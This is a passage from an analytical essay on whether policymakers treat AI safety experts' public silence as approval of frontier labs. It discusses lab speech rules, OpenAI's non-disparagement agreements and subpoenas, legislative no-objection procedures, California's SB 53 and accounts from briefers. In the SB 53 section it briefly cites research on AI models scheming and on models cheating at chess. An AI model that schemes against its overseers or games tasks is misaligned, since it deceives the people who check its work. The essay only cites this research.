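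Other experts hold back because they only partly agree with the critics. Carlsmith considers it extremely important to restrain AI development, but he doesn't think people worried about safety should work on that alone. He argues that restraint mostly provides time for research on making AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. An expert who thinks this way might read a call for a halt, agree with part of it and not sign. An official could easily discover such disagreement, but he would have to read the public forums where the experts argue about it. Unlike experts under a gag rule, these experts don't all stay quiet for the same reason, and their opinions may differ from one another.

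### What labs let their staff say

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his own work there. He may write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications team informally updated. He felt good about these terms but expected some social pressure, and said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He was already a well-known writer when he negotiated, and a junior engineer may not get the same terms.

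OpenAI also says its staff can speak. In October 2025 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company had told staff they were free to give their views on regulation even when they disagreed with the company. As an example, he said that during the debate over SB 1047, OpenAI told employees they could sign a petition supporting the bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Kwon's posts in full in *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary.

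On the same day, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized how the company was treating its critics. Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) quotes the opening of his post, which he called "possibly a risk to my whole career". Achiam did speak, which supports Kwon. But Kwon had promised freedom to disagree about regulation, and Achiam evidently felt much less safe criticizing the company's conduct.

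The former OpenAI employee who described the company's review of publications to Transformer said the review changed which projects people took on, because researchers who expected a refusal didn't want to put in the work. This effect is very hard to detect, since a journalist may learn of a paper the company blocked but not of one nobody started. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. If that is right, silence from staff at such a lab may even hint at disapproval, because those who like a new framework can praise it more easily than those who dislike it can object.

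An official can ask a lab for its written rules on public statements. Because the same rules cover all staff, he should treat their collective silence as little more informative than one employee's. But written rules can mislead him. The Future of Life Institute judged that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticize the company.

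### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented case of enforced silence involved former OpenAI employees. In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all of their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that they had already earned. Piper put its likely value in the millions of dollars.

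The secrecy mattered as much as the ban. An official who knows that a former employee can't speak will ignore her silence, but in this case he had no way of knowing. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, says that OpenAI had prevented hundreds of people from criticizing it, and that many current employees hadn't realized this was happening. People who had signed and meant to comply would have stayed silent even if they disapproved (s = 1), so their silence was no evidence of approval, however many of them an official looked at.

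OpenAI backed down within days. In a memo to former employees, it said it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from it unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, but Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* describes leaked documents, signed by him and other executives, that suggest he had.

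Outsiders still couldn't tell who was free to speak, because few people publicly confirmed their release. The LessWrong post compares such confirmations to "warrant canaries", statements that some companies used to post on their websites saying they had never received a secret order to hand over client data. If an order came, the company could legally delete the statement, and users would infer that it had received one. Former employees can do something similar by announcing that no agreement binds them, so that outsiders know whose silence to discount. This helps an official estimate s, though it doesn't make anyone more willing to object.

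The release was also a rough test of whether the contract had been the main reason people stayed silent, since a wave of criticism should have followed if it was. Some criticism did follow. In June 2024 a group of current and former lab employees published an open letter, but Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying accusations thin. The only specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, an organizer who had worked at OpenAI, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The letter attributed the lack of detail to agreements that still bound employees.

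*Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed a letter in April 2025 against the company's plan to become a for-profit. Those nine are a small share of OpenAI's hundreds of former employees. The rest may have approved of the plan or had no view on it, but they may also have kept quiet for other reasons, such as a new job in the industry. Although the contract certainly silenced people, ending it did not reveal widespread dissent.

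OpenAI was not the only lab to face this accusation. Carlsmith's list of controversies about Anthropic includes "secret non-disparagement agreements".

### Access, money and neutrality

Evaluators need labs' models to do their work. David Krueger, a Montreal professor who sat on the 2026 index panel, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best systems, and that work without access can feel less relevant. An evaluator who gets early access from a lab therefore has an obvious reason not to annoy it. But Transformer's article doesn't name anyone who suppressed a criticism to keep access, so this is a plausible motive for silence, not an observed cause. Evaluators' reports generally say who gave them access, so officials can often see the dependence, but not whether it changed what the evaluators wrote. Because a few labs control access to the best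 models, the same worry could affect most evaluators at once.

Funding is also concentrated. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Transformer also reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading labs. Safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area typically have close friends or partners at a leading lab, according to Transformer, so criticizing a lab can mean criticizing a friend's or partner's employer.

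Officials can look up grants but are unlikely to know who shares a house. Funding and housing ties both connect many people, so they could in principle keep a large part of the field quiet together, but the evidence that they do is weak. Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, still published an article that described these ties and accused the labs of "safety-washing".

Some institutions are silent because they have a no-position policy, a standing rule against supporting or opposing bills or companies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that publishes on AI, states in its reports that it "does not take specific policy positions" and that the opinions in them are their authors' own. An organization with such a rule stays silent whatever its staff think. This is among the least misleading kinds of silence because officials can find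 the rule in the small print, though they may not read it.

Charity law explains only part of the silence. An ordinary American charity may not support or oppose candidates for public office, and lobbying on legislation may not be a substantial part of its work. A cautious charity might therefore stay out of a fight over a bill, but neither restriction prevents it from calling a lab's safety framework inadequate. The restrictions are public and apply to all such charities, so officials have little excuse for taking a charity's silence about a bill as approval of a lab's position on it.

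### OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics with no ties to a lab may still fear retaliation. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had worked on the bill. OpenAI issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Among other things, OpenAI demanded all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53.

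Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, got a similar demand. He said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI and received subpoenas. The San Francisco Foundation, one of the recipients, reproduced the opening of NBC's report in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

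Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine for anyone who steps into a lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or a competitor was behind these groups. He said requests for "all" documents are standard and lawyers then negotiate them down. According to The Decoder, he also said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode. He also pointed to a letter in which OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements, which he thought could have exempted the largest developers. Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk and funding, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI demanded everything Encode had on a bill that, by Calvin's account, Musk had nothing to do with.

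The subpoenas did not silence the two best-known recipients. Calvin held back most of the details while officials were deciding on SB 53 and shared them only after the governor had signed it, though the *San Francisco Standard* had already reported the subpoena. He told Goldman that he hadn't wanted the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, later sat on the panel that gave OpenAI its C.

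Johnston said the demand hadn't worked on him but might have if he had been less experienced or more easily intimidated. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, reports that news coverage of the case later led insurance brokers to refuse to cover Johnston's organization, which he saw as another way to constrain its speech. Groups that gave in would be unlikely to announce it, so the public record overrepresents those that didn't. One well-publicized subpoena could discourage many groups from criticizing OpenAI, and officials couldn't observe which ones had stayed silent for that reason.

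People with such fears may speak anonymously. The former employee who described OpenAI's review process to Transformer asked for anonymity because he was worried about professional retaliation. His complaint reached the public, but an official who didn't know it was his would still count him as silent.

### Objections made in private

Some people who seem silent have already raised objections with their lab. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as NBC Los Angeles reported. He added that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, which outsiders would have had little reason to suspect before he left.

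Other critics go directly to officials. OpenAI's subpoenas sought Calvin's messages with California legislators, and Johnston's list would have included congressional offices. Legislators who have heard an expert's objections in private won't take her public silence as approval, but colleagues who haven't heard them may.

Outsiders, including policymakers, don't hear the objections that staff raise inside a lab. These objections may still be the most effective kind if managers listen, and staff who expect managers to listen have less reason to go public. A lab that handles internal criticism well could therefore look the same from outside as one where nobody disagrees or where staff are afraid to say so.

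## How do legislatures and agencies treat the absence of objection?

Legislatures and agencies handle far more business than their members can examine, so they have rules that let a decision go ahead when nobody objects. These rules are the clearest evidence that officials act on silence. They don't show that officials take silence as approval, because some of the rules apply even if the silent people never read the proposal.

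### Rules that give silence an effect

A US federal agency normally makes a regulation by publishing a proposal, taking comments and then issuing a final version. For a change it expects nobody to mind, it can issue a direct final rule instead. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2024), which advises agencies on procedure, the agency publishes the rule and asks for comments at the same time, and the rule takes effect only if no significant adverse comment arrives. Agencies typically allow thirty days for objections and put the rule into force after sixty. If such a comment arrives, the agency withdraws the rule and usually reissues it as an ordinary proposal.

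Agencies have used this procedure thousands of times, according to a blog post from the Yale Journal on Regulation (2021). Its author thought a recent court decision had exposed a weakness in the procedure's legal basis. Agencies have disagreed about what counts as an objection. When ACUS (1995) reviewed the practice, some agencies accepted a mere notice that an adverse comment was coming. Others required the commenter to oppose the rule or suggest a change, and did not count proposals that would simply expand it. ACUS recommended counting any comment that explains why the rule would be inappropriate, and an agency repeated that definition in the Federal Register (1996). If an agency disregarded proposals to expand a rule, a safety expert who wrote that an AI rule should cover more models would have counted as not objecting.

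Legislatures use similar shortcuts. In the US Senate, a senator can ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill without a recorded vote, and the bill passes if no senator objects. California's committees have consent calendars, lists of bills that members approve together. At one hearing transcribed by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization, the Assembly's privacy committee had 16 bills on its agenda and planned to take two of them in a single motion. To reach the consent calendar for a floor vote, a bill needs a unanimous committee vote, a request from its author and no opposition from anyone present at the committee meeting, so an expert who dislikes the bill but doesn't attend does not keep it off the calendar.

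The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, can adopt some texts through a "silence procedure", set out in its *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009). The country holding the presidency circulates a text and sets a deadline, normally three working days. If no member objects in time, the Council treats the text as adopted. It may do this only for replies to questions from members of the European Parliament, appointments to two advisory committees, decisions to consult other bodies, and the conduct of foreign policy over a dedicated message network, for which the usual three days don't apply. The procedure is still in use. In the Council's *Simplified Written Procedure* (2026), a notice dated 23 July, the presidency proposed adopting a set of replies this way.

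The Council's ministers also approve "A items" without discussion. Any member can still give an opinion on an A item or have a statement put in the minutes, and if a member asks, the item comes off the agenda unless the Council decides otherwise. A government can therefore let a measure through and record its reservations at the same meeting. People who design such procedures evidently don't assume that everyone who lets a measure pass supports it.

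In most of these cases, someone judged the matter uncontroversial before objections were invited. The agency picks rules it expects nobody to oppose, and the member states' ambassadors examine the Council's draft replies and appointments before the deadline starts to run. Silence then confirms what officials already thought, as it did for the official in the earlier model, who was 80% sure of approval before he listened for objections.

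The Council's procedure also leaves little doubt about what silence means, because every government receives the text, knows the deadline, knows that saying nothing means adoption, and can stop the text with one message. A lab that publishes a safety framework doesn't send it to specific people or set a deadline for objections, and experts who object can't stop it. Direct final rules are a closer comparison, because any member of the public may object and most will never hear of the rule. Agencies accept this weakness because the rules are supposed to be minor, but a lab's plan for preventing a catastrophe is not a minor matter.

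### Uncontroversial or approved?

An official who treats a matter as uncontroversial expects no trouble if she lets it go ahead. She can expect this without having considered whether the relevant experts approve. The formal procedures show that officials often act on the expectation of no trouble. The claim that officials read silence as approval is true only if they also believe that the experts approve.

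When an official asks no questions and the lab carries on, it is hard to tell from outside whether she thinks the matter is uncontroversial or believes that the evaluators who test labs' models are satisfied. The difference becomes visible when somebody objects. If she only thought the matter uncontroversial, a credible objection from anyone should change her mind, but if she believed the evaluators were satisfied, she may still believe it after a campaign group objects.

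Critics have publicly graded the labs since 2024, so an official who follows AI closely is unlikely to think the labs' frameworks are uncontroversial, though she might still believe that the quieter experts are content with them. An official who doesn't follow AI may never have heard the critics, and may treat the frameworks as uncontroversial without having any opinion about what experts think. A single well-publicized complaint might be enough to change what this second official does, but the first would need to hear from the particular experts she is relying on.

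### California's lists of supporters and opponents

Before a California committee votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis that explains the bill and lists the organizations that have registered support or opposition. Registering a position is easy. At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on SB 53, California's AI safety bill, chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, and then let anyone else give their name, organization and position (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, hearing transcript, 2025). At another hearing, also recorded by CalMatters, she pointed people to the committee's online portal and told them, "We do read all the letters submitted." An objection sent this way probably reaches the committee, unlike one posted on a specialist forum.

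Staff sometimes record that nobody objected. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 566*, an analysis of a 2025 bill on privacy settings in web browsers, states, "No timely opposition was received." This covers only letters that arrived on time, not the views of companies that wrote late, complained privately or never heard of the bill. The staff named Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, among the bill's supporters, but they didn't count anyone's silence as support in the sentence about opposition.

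Some other states collect more, according to a chart compiled by Reinvent Albany (2026), a New York watchdog group. Wisconsin makes lobbyists list their positions on legislation. In Colorado, lobbyists' clients must report whether they support a bill, oppose it, want to amend it or are only "monitoring" it. A client who is monitoring a bill plainly knows about it, so officials can tell that the client is neutral rather than unaware. The official analysis of SB 53 listed organizations under support, opposition, and "oppose unless amended", with no category for monitoring.

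### Who was missing from the SB 53 analysis

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the hearing on 11 September 2025, has 56 entries in its support list, although three are versions of Encode's name. It lists five business groups as opposed and four more as opposed unless the bill's author amended it.

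Much of the AI safety community is on the support list, including the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project, the AI Futures Project, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Redwood Research. Anthropic is also on it. METR, Apollo Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety appear on none of the lists, and neither do OpenAI, Google or Meta.

These absences are hard to interpret. In the Council's silence procedure, everyone knows in advance that silence counts in favor of the text. But an organization missing from the lists on a California bill has neither objected to the bill nor supported it. A legislator could conclude that METR had no problem with SB 53, or that METR thought the labs were doing well enough without it, and nothing in the lists supports one conclusion over the other.

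Such a guess can be badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety was very unlikely to think that labs needed no regulation, since its lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, the stricter bill of the year before. Bennett also cited the center's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a paper by Apollo's researchers on scheming by AI models, and press coverage of work by Palisade Research, another absent group, on models that cheat at chess. So he used evidence from organizations whose positions on the bill he did not have. The committee might have learned their positions by asking, but the analysis doesn't record whether anyone did.

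Other absences probably had different causes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt and may have considered a disclosure law irrelevant. METR may have stayed out of the fight over the bill because it tests models with the labs' cooperation. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which was on the "oppose unless amended" list, so they could object without doing so in their own names. It would be understandable but wrong for a legislator to treat Meta's absence and METR's as the same kind of silence.

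Even the support list is less informative than it looks, because the bill had changed since the committee passed an earlier version in July. By September, it no longer required independent audits from 2030, and the maximum civil penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. It also no longer protected whistleblowers who were contractors, which Bennett noted left out third parties such as auditors and the people labs hire to attack their models. The latest changes had appeared in print only late the week before, and he warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

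So a group that had backed the bill because of the audits could still appear as a supporter after the audits were removed. The analysis comes close to treating silence as approval, since a group that says nothing about an amendment stays on the list. Bennett warned his readers about this problem, which is a small piece of evidence that legislative staff can think sensibly about why a group might not have objected.

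Opponents who spoke up had a visible effect on the bill. Bennett said it had been narrowed in an effort to meet their concerns, and the business groups' letter acknowledged the improvements while asking for more. This doesn't show that silence hurt the safety side, because the bill's supporters had spoken too. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1 on the day of the hearing, with two members not voting (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2025), and the full Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

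The lists were about a bill, but the analysis also described a lab's framework. Under arguments in support, Bennett reproduced one letter, from Anthropic. In it, the company described its RSP and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Legislators who read that section got a lab's account of its own policy with no outside expert's assessment alongside it. A later analysis from the California Legislature referred readers to the September one, so the September analysis probably reached people outside the committee.

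The committee had invited comments on SB 53, not on Anthropic's policy, so an expert who disliked the policy had no particular reason to say so there. A hurried reader might still have concluded that nobody disputed such frameworks, but there is no record of any legislator drawing a conclusion from the missing names.

### When nobody complains

Political scientists have studied what legislators do when no one complains, though mostly without AI or experts in mind. For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973), John Kingdon interviewed members of the US House of Representatives in 1969 about how they had decided on 15 votes, soon after they had voted. In his account, members first ask whether a vote is controversial. If it isn't, they vote with everyone else and give it little more thought. If it is, they consider whether the people who matter to them, such as constituents, trusted colleagues,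 party leaders and interest groups, disagree with one another.

If members still work this way, they think about a matter only when someone objects. But the members Kingdon described saw no dispute and moved on, without inferring that the silent were in favor. His interviews recorded how members explained their votes, and he did not ask what they believed about people they had not heard from. Members also have to do something when a vote is called, but they usually don't when a lab releases a model or framework.

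In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) contrasted two ways for Congress to supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members and their staff look for wrongdoing by reading documents, holding hearings and commissioning studies. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, complain and seek a remedy. They argued that members sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols waste time on conduct that no constituent minds, while a member who responds to a complaint can claim credit for fixing the problem. They reasoned from members' incentives and did not test what members infer when no one complains.

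A legislator who waits for someone to raise an alarm won't look into a problem that nobody reports, whatever she thinks the silence means. Expert silence could therefore do great harm even if no official ever mistook it for approval. In ordinary regulation, the people an agency harms tend to notice and complain. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe are the general public, and the harm hasn't happened yet, so somebody who understands the systems has to raise the alarm on their behalf. If the people best placed to do that stay quiet because they fear losing their jobs or access, officials who rely on alarms won't hear about the danger.

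Hall and Miler (2008) point out that the theory relies on aggrieved groups always speaking up, and that political scientists know much less about when individual legislators then decide to step in. Congress has also given most agencies a procedure for complaints. Labs have no such procedure because they are private companies to which Congress has delegated no power. SB 53 created something similar for California. It lets the public report critical safety incidents to the state and protects certain lab employees who report dangers. A state official who receives no reports will have the same difficulty as McCubbins and Schwartz's legislators in telling whether nothing is wrong or problems are going unreported.

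The best evidence that objections affect legislation comes from states that make groups report their positions on bills. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used such records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin and found that lobbying predicts what happens to a bill, especially when groups lobby against it. Lobbying did not seem to win over the legislators on the committee that handled each bill, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Researchers usually lack such records, and Butler and Miller note that studies have often covered only prominent bills or those that got far enough to leave a record.

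This suggests that opposition works partly by keeping a bill from coming up, and that a bill without opponents has an easier path. Legislative leaders may prefer to spend their limited time on bills that won't cause a fight, whether or not they think the silent groups like those bills. The results are also correlations, and lobbyists may join the opposition to bills that are already in trouble. The positions came from organized interests of all kinds, most of which don't have standing comparable to an independent evaluator's.

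The result is also hard to apply to labs. Opponents of a bill want the legislature to do nothing, which is what it does with most bills anyway. Experts who object to a lab's framework usually want officials to act, for example by opening an inquiry or passing a new law. The lab's policy takes effect without a vote, so critics cannot block it by keeping it off the agenda. Labs therefore have the advantage of opposition when they fight a safety bill, but safety experts get little of it when they criticize a lab.

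### What officials conclude from the people they do hear

Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) comes closest to formalizing the claim's reasoning. In her model, many people each have a little private information about whether a policy is bad, and protesting is a burden to them. A political leader can't see their information but can see how many people protest, and changes the policy if the number is high enough. The leader also knows that some people would protest regardless of their information, and so discounts their part of the turnout.

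Suppose, for example, that 30 experts would denounce any framework a lab produced, and that another 70 would object only if they found a real fault. An official who knows this learns nothing from those 30 objections, because he expected them. If 32 experts object, he concludes that only two of the other 70 found a fault. If 65 object, he concludes that half of the 70 did, and he may act.

In this example, the official is right to treat the moderates' silence as evidence that the framework is acceptable. This would explain why one objection from a cautious evaluator might count for more than a dozen from committed campaigners.

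For this to work, the official has to know roughly how many experts there are, which of them would object to anything, and how much the rest stand to lose by speaking. If he underestimates that loss, he will mistake fear for contentment, as in the earlier model. Lohmann derived what a rational leader would do, so her model doesn't show whether real officials reason this way or estimate those losses correctly.

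Some evidence suggests that congressional staff are poor judges of other people's opinions. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior congressional aides in 2016. Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion* reports that the respondents were chiefs of staff and legislative directors from 91 offices, about a sixth of Congress. The researchers asked them to estimate how many people in their district or state supported each of five policies, including a higher minimum wage and repeal of the Affordable Care Act. The aides' answers were systematically wrong when compared with estimates of actual opinion.

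Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues report that aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more distorted views of what their constituents wanted. The aides' own opinions also affected their guesses about what other people thought.

Both patterns could lead officials to overestimate how much experts approve of a lab. An aide who hears mostly from labs may assume that other experts largely agree with them. An aide who likes a lab's framework may assume that experts like it too, whether or not they stay silent. In the second case, more objections might help less than the safety community hopes, unless they reach the aide directly.

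However, the survey was about voters, and estimating the opinions of a whole district is a different task from guessing what a few dozen specialists think. The causation behind the link with business groups may also be reversed, if aides who already misjudge their constituents prefer to talk to business. The survey also didn't measure how aides interpreted silence. An aide could be wrong about her district because she trusted a vivid letter, without considering the people who hadn't written.

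Officials can ask AI experts for their opinions instead of inferring them from public silence. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, draws on interviews and a survey of congressional staff. It found that congressional offices seek out stakeholders' opinions as well as responding to those they receive. But an official has to know whom to ask, and if she relies on existing contacts, she may hear only from people whose opinions she already knows.

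Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang found in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025) that congressional committees cited more science when Democrats controlled them than when Republicans did. A citation shows that staff found a piece of research useful, but not that they knew what the researchers thought of the policy, as Bennett's use of Apollo's paper illustrates. Citation counts also leave out every expert whom nobody cited, so they can't show how a committee interpreted an expert's silence.

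### Experiments on legislators

The strongest test of whether outside expertise changes legislators' positions found no effect. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between March 2016 and March 2018. Each lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about real bills, and the researchers measured whether those legislators were more likely to support the bills in public.

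The first experiment covered 81 of the 99 members of a southern state's lower house and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. Some members got face-to-face briefings from a citizen advocate who was a disabled veteran. Others got the same information from a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, and the rest got no briefing. Members who got no briefing cosponsored the bills 16.3% of the time, compared with 13.5% for those assigned to the advocate and 26.7% for those assigned to the staffer.

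The other three experiments were in a northern state, with roughly 200 legislators in each. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association, sent information about education funding and asked legislators to tweet their support. Very few did. In the lobbyist's first attempt, 1.4% of those who got the information tweeted, compared with 2.9% of those who didn't. When the experiment was repeated a year later, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%, and in the last experiment nobody in either group tweeted. None of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

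Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates, but their figures support this only weakly. By chance, the staffer they studied received a disproportionate share of two popular bills. Adjusting for differences between bills cut his estimated effect from over 10 percentage points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. The researchers trust this estimate more because an earlier experiment with the same staffer found an increase of about 5 points.

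If legislators do trust their own staff more, the people who write bill analyses may matter more than experts' public statements. One sentence in an analysis noting that independent evaluators had not been consulted could influence legislators more than several critical blog posts. Adding it would also take little effort and would keep readers from mistaking silence for approval.

In the first and last experiments, legislators in the comparison group heard nothing from the lobbyist, and they supported the bills about as often as those he contacted. This gives some support to the view that expert silence hardly matters, but these legislators had no reason to expect a briefing, so they had no silence to interpret. The lobbyists were also asking for support, and Butler and Miller found that lobbying predicts a bill's fate best when it opposes the bill. A warning from a scientist with no financial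 interest might work differently. Camp and colleagues add that lobbying may have more influence earlier, before a bill's content is settled, and in places less public than social media.

None of these studies varied expert silence directly, and no published experiment appears to have done so with officials of any kind. Researchers could design one without much difficulty by giving legislative aides the same one-page summary of a lab's safety framework and varying only the information about experts. One group would read that independent experts had seen the framework and none had publicly objected. A second would also read that some of these experts depended on the lab for access to its models. A third would read that two of the experts had objected, and a fourth would get no information about experts. The aides would then estimate what share of the experts approved of the framework and say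 whether they would recommend a hearing on it.

If the first group gave higher estimates of approval than the fourth, the aides would be reading silence as approval. If mentioning access brought the estimates back down, they would also be capable of discounting the silence. If silence made them less interested in a hearing without changing their estimates of approval, they would be treating the framework as uncontroversial. However, the experimenters would have pointed out the silence, whereas aides would have to notice it themselves in their ordinary work. To address this, the researchers could ask the fourth group what else they wanted to know before mentioning experts, and count how many asked what independent experts thought.

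## What have officials said about expert silence on AI?

The closest thing to direct evidence of how officials interpret experts' silence about AI is what officials have told the people who brief them, along with a few letters, bills and speeches. Most of the briefers campaign for AI regulation, and they wrote about their meetings to encourage other campaigners or raise money, not to study silence. But they describe what officials knew before the meetings, which is relevant to whether those officials could have noticed a silence.

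### The briefers and their meetings

The most detailed accounts are British. Leticia García Martínez advises ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at everything. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes her first meetings, and its sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, continues the account to February 2026. Later totals appear in an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

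Two accounts come from Washington. Akash Wasil met congressional staff there in 2023, and Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for mandatory audits of the most advanced models. Two more come from people who brief European officials. One is a 2026 forum comment by a man who talks to ministerial advisers and senior civil servants. The other is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank.

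| Who reports | Officials and period | Meetings | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil | US congressional staff, May and June 2023 | 50 to 70 | Presented the Center for AI Safety's policy ideas |
| Green-Lowe | US Congress, June 2023 to spring 2025 | 406 | Was asking donors to keep his organization open |
| García Martínez, first account | UK parliamentarians, late 2024 to mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians, plus 8 meetings with staff only | Works for ControlAI |
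| García Martínez, second account | UK parliamentarians, September 2024 to February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them with staff only | Works for ControlAI |
| lgonza | UK parliamentarians, December 2024 to 5 May 2026 | Over 160 | Collaborates with ControlAI and recommends funding it |
| The European commenter | Ministerial advisers and senior civil servants, up to 2026 | Not given | Wants more people to brief officials |
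| The head of CeSIA | European and international officials, about two years to 2026 | Not given | Runs a think tank that does this work |

The three British totals overlap, so they can't be added together. Green-Lowe's group held 406 meetings with far fewer than 406 people, because it met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter.

### Officials who had never heard the argument

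The briefers agree that most officials knew very little about AI. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with it, mainly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few followed the wider debate. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of whom deal mostly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

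Green-Lowe was startled by how many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. In a later post, which García Martínez quotes, he described a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply inspect a large language model to see how it works, and a district office director who asked him for material explaining what a data center is. García Martínez uses these stories to support her own impression of Westminster, but they come from Green-Lowe, so she isn't a second source on Congress.

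Wasil's meetings came earlier, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. He had asked other people in AI governance about meeting congressional staff, and the vast majority had never talked to any. He concluded that Congress had no settled opinions on AI policy and that many people there wanted to learn. By his account, the community's almost complete silence towards Congress had left staff without a view, but he didn't describe them as reassured.

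The European commenter guessed that perhaps 2% of the policymakers he dealt with had heard enough about catastrophic risk to have an opinion. Another 10% or so had heard something, mostly dismissals like those of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks such fears are misplaced. The remaining 88% had never discussed the subject, and he said they included people in very important AI governance jobs. The head of CeSIA similarly estimated that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Few people do this work in Europe, so the two estimates may not be independent.

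Officials who have never heard of the danger or the experts can't read the experts' silence as approval, whatever the reasons for that silence. If the commenter's guess is right, at most 12% of the officials he meets could be reading it that way. Most of that 12% have an opinion because an expert told them there was nothing to worry about, so they are responding to what an expert said, not to silence.

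Unaware officials may still be comfortable with what labs do. One parliamentarian, after hearing about the risks, told García Martínez that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for!" The head of CeSIA often senses an unspoken belief that the people building AI must know how to make it safe. These officials trust companies in general, and they formed that trust without thinking about outside experts.

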